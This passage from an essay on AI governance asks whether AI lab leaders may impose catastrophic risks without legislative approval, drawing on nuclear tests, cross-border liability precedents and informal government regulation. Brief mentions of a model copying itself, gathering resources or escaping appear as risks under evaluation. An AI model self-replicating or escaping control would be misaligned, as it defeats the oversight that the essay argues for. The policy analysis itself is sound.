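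An agency that couldn't tell whether a model's risk was one in a million or one in a hundred would have to refuse to approve it, and for now that might mean refusing the most capable models. Otherwise the ceiling would give companies the stamp of approval that Westover and Sheffield fear. The permission could meet all three conditions in principle if the legislature voted for a low ceiling and a competent agency could apply it. With a ceiling of 2 percent for each release, the permission would fail, because it is very hard to see why an informed outsider who wanted to see her children grow up would accept that risk.

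### Deciding alone to take a catastrophic gamble

The last candidate permission worries people most. It would let a lab leader go ahead with a model that she believes carries a serious chance of disaster, if she concludes that the benefits justify the risk.

The first nuclear test, in July 1945, is a partial precedent. Some physicists had wondered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them studied the question and found it very unlikely, but Häggström notes that they ended their report by calling further work "highly desirable". Similarly, in its 2023 safety report on GPT-4, OpenAI, which had by then decided to release the model, concluded that it probably couldn't yet copy itself and gather resources on its own, and said that more research was needed.

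No regulated version of the role could include this permission, because the role is regulated only if an agency can refuse. A legislature could still try to grant it by passing a law that let licensed chief executives take such risks at their own discretion. The law would formally meet the condition of public endorsement, since representatives would have voted for it. But nobody could correct the chief executive in time, and the people at risk would have agreed to bear any risk that one person thought worthwhile. The law would give a chief executive the kind of discretion that judges have in Rawls's example of telishment.

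Emergencies sometimes justify acting without authority, as when a passer-by breaks a window to save a child. She might say that she had no time to get authority because a careless rival was a week from finishing. But a company needs months to train a frontier model, so she would have had plenty of time to call the regulator, and the regulator could have stopped the rival as well.

Amodei accepts more of this than most of his peers do. He wrote that if Anthropic came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely, "we would stop". Mowshowitz replies that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks it can be, or how he would find out if he were wrong. The same few people would have to notice the evidence, believe it and give up the business. An outside agency is useful even if those people are entirely sincere, because its staff can accept the evidence without changing their minds about their life's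 work.

### People in other countries

Congress can accept a risk for Americans. If it set the ceiling at one in a million, about 340 of the 8,000 expected deaths would be American, since the United States has about 340 million people. The other 7,660 or so would be among people who can't vote members of Congress in or out.

Countries are sometimes held responsible for dangers they license at home. In the 1930s, fumes from a smelter at Trail, British Columbia, damaged farms across the border in Washington State. The smelter was lawful in Canada, but that gave its owners no right to damage American crops, and in 1941 an international tribunal held Canada responsible and ordered limits on the smelter's operation.

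A defender of national licences can point out that countries routinely expose each other to small risks, such as airliners crossing foreign cities and satellites falling back to Earth. These risks are tolerable partly because most countries both impose and bear them, and partly because damage is compensated. In 1978 a Soviet satellite carrying a nuclear reactor broke up over northern Canada. A treaty both countries had joined made the launching state liable for damage on the ground, and the Soviet Union eventually paid C$3 million. A national licence for AI could justify risks of this kind abroad, provided the lab's government accepted similar liability. It couldn't justify a risk of extinction, because few countries impose such a risk on others and compensation would be impossible.

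Other governments can protect their citizens only in part, because keeping a product out of their own markets doesn't stop a dangerous model from escaping in San Francisco. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, claimed in September that his country had in effect already banned superintelligence, since it lacked the infrastructure to build it and copyright law stood in the way. Breese (2026) notes in *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety* that no country has a law specifically on superintelligence. Even if Narayan were right, people in Britain would be no safer from a system built elsewhere.

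A treaty would do more, but requiring every government to agree would give each a veto and recreate Hansson's society of stalemates among about 190 countries. A more realistic standard would require a large majority of countries, including poor ones with no AI industry, to accept a shared ceiling and have their own inspectors. Britain has made a small start. Its government has an institute that tests Anthropic's models, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to use the country's G20 presidency next year to start work on a global code. Amodei also intends his principles for other countries' laws. Until something like this standard exists, an American licence would give lab leaders a much weaker answer to a Kenyan farmer than to an American one.

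### While the law is missing

Lab leaders can fairly complain that they can't obey a law Congress hasn't passed. If legislators take five more years, it seems unreasonable to expect the labs to wait, and perhaps their leaders need some interim authority to act as the regulator would.

Until the legislature acts, lab leaders have a good deal of freedom, but most of it isn't special. They may sell models whose risks fall on informed customers, refuse to release a model, slow down, protect their security plans and invite outsiders to inspect them. If the race defence is sound, they may rely on that too, as anyone could. But they don't gain the legislature's power just because it hasn't used it. Similarly, if a town has no judge, the two parties to a lawsuit may settle their dispute, but they don't gain a judge's power to sentence someone else.

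The government has filled some of the gap informally. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) describes how in June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, while the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit its next release. Officials lifted both restrictions within weeks, after private negotiations. The paper cites the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who call this "presidential regulation" and think it less transparent, accountable and stable than a statute. An order to stop gives a lab leader a strong reason to stop. But when officials lift the order after private talks, it is hard to say what they have accepted on the public's behalf, so lifting it gives her little permission.

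Labs could set up a better system among themselves. Hassabis has suggested a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers and can expel them from the business. FINRA has that power because federal law backs it and a government commission supervises it. Without either, an AI version would depend on its members' willingness to stay, but it could at least let people from outside a company judge that company's models.

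Companies can also follow the law before it exists, which is roughly how Amodei presents Anthropic's steps. This is good conduct, and it gives Congress evidence about what works. But it doesn't give Anthropic the permissions that the law would, just as someone who has driven carefully for years without a licence still has to take the test. A company that stands to gain those permissions should also do nothing to delay the law. The October draft would have stopped the government from acting until a catastrophe was imminent, so it counts against Anthropic more than the 14-day wait counts in its favour.
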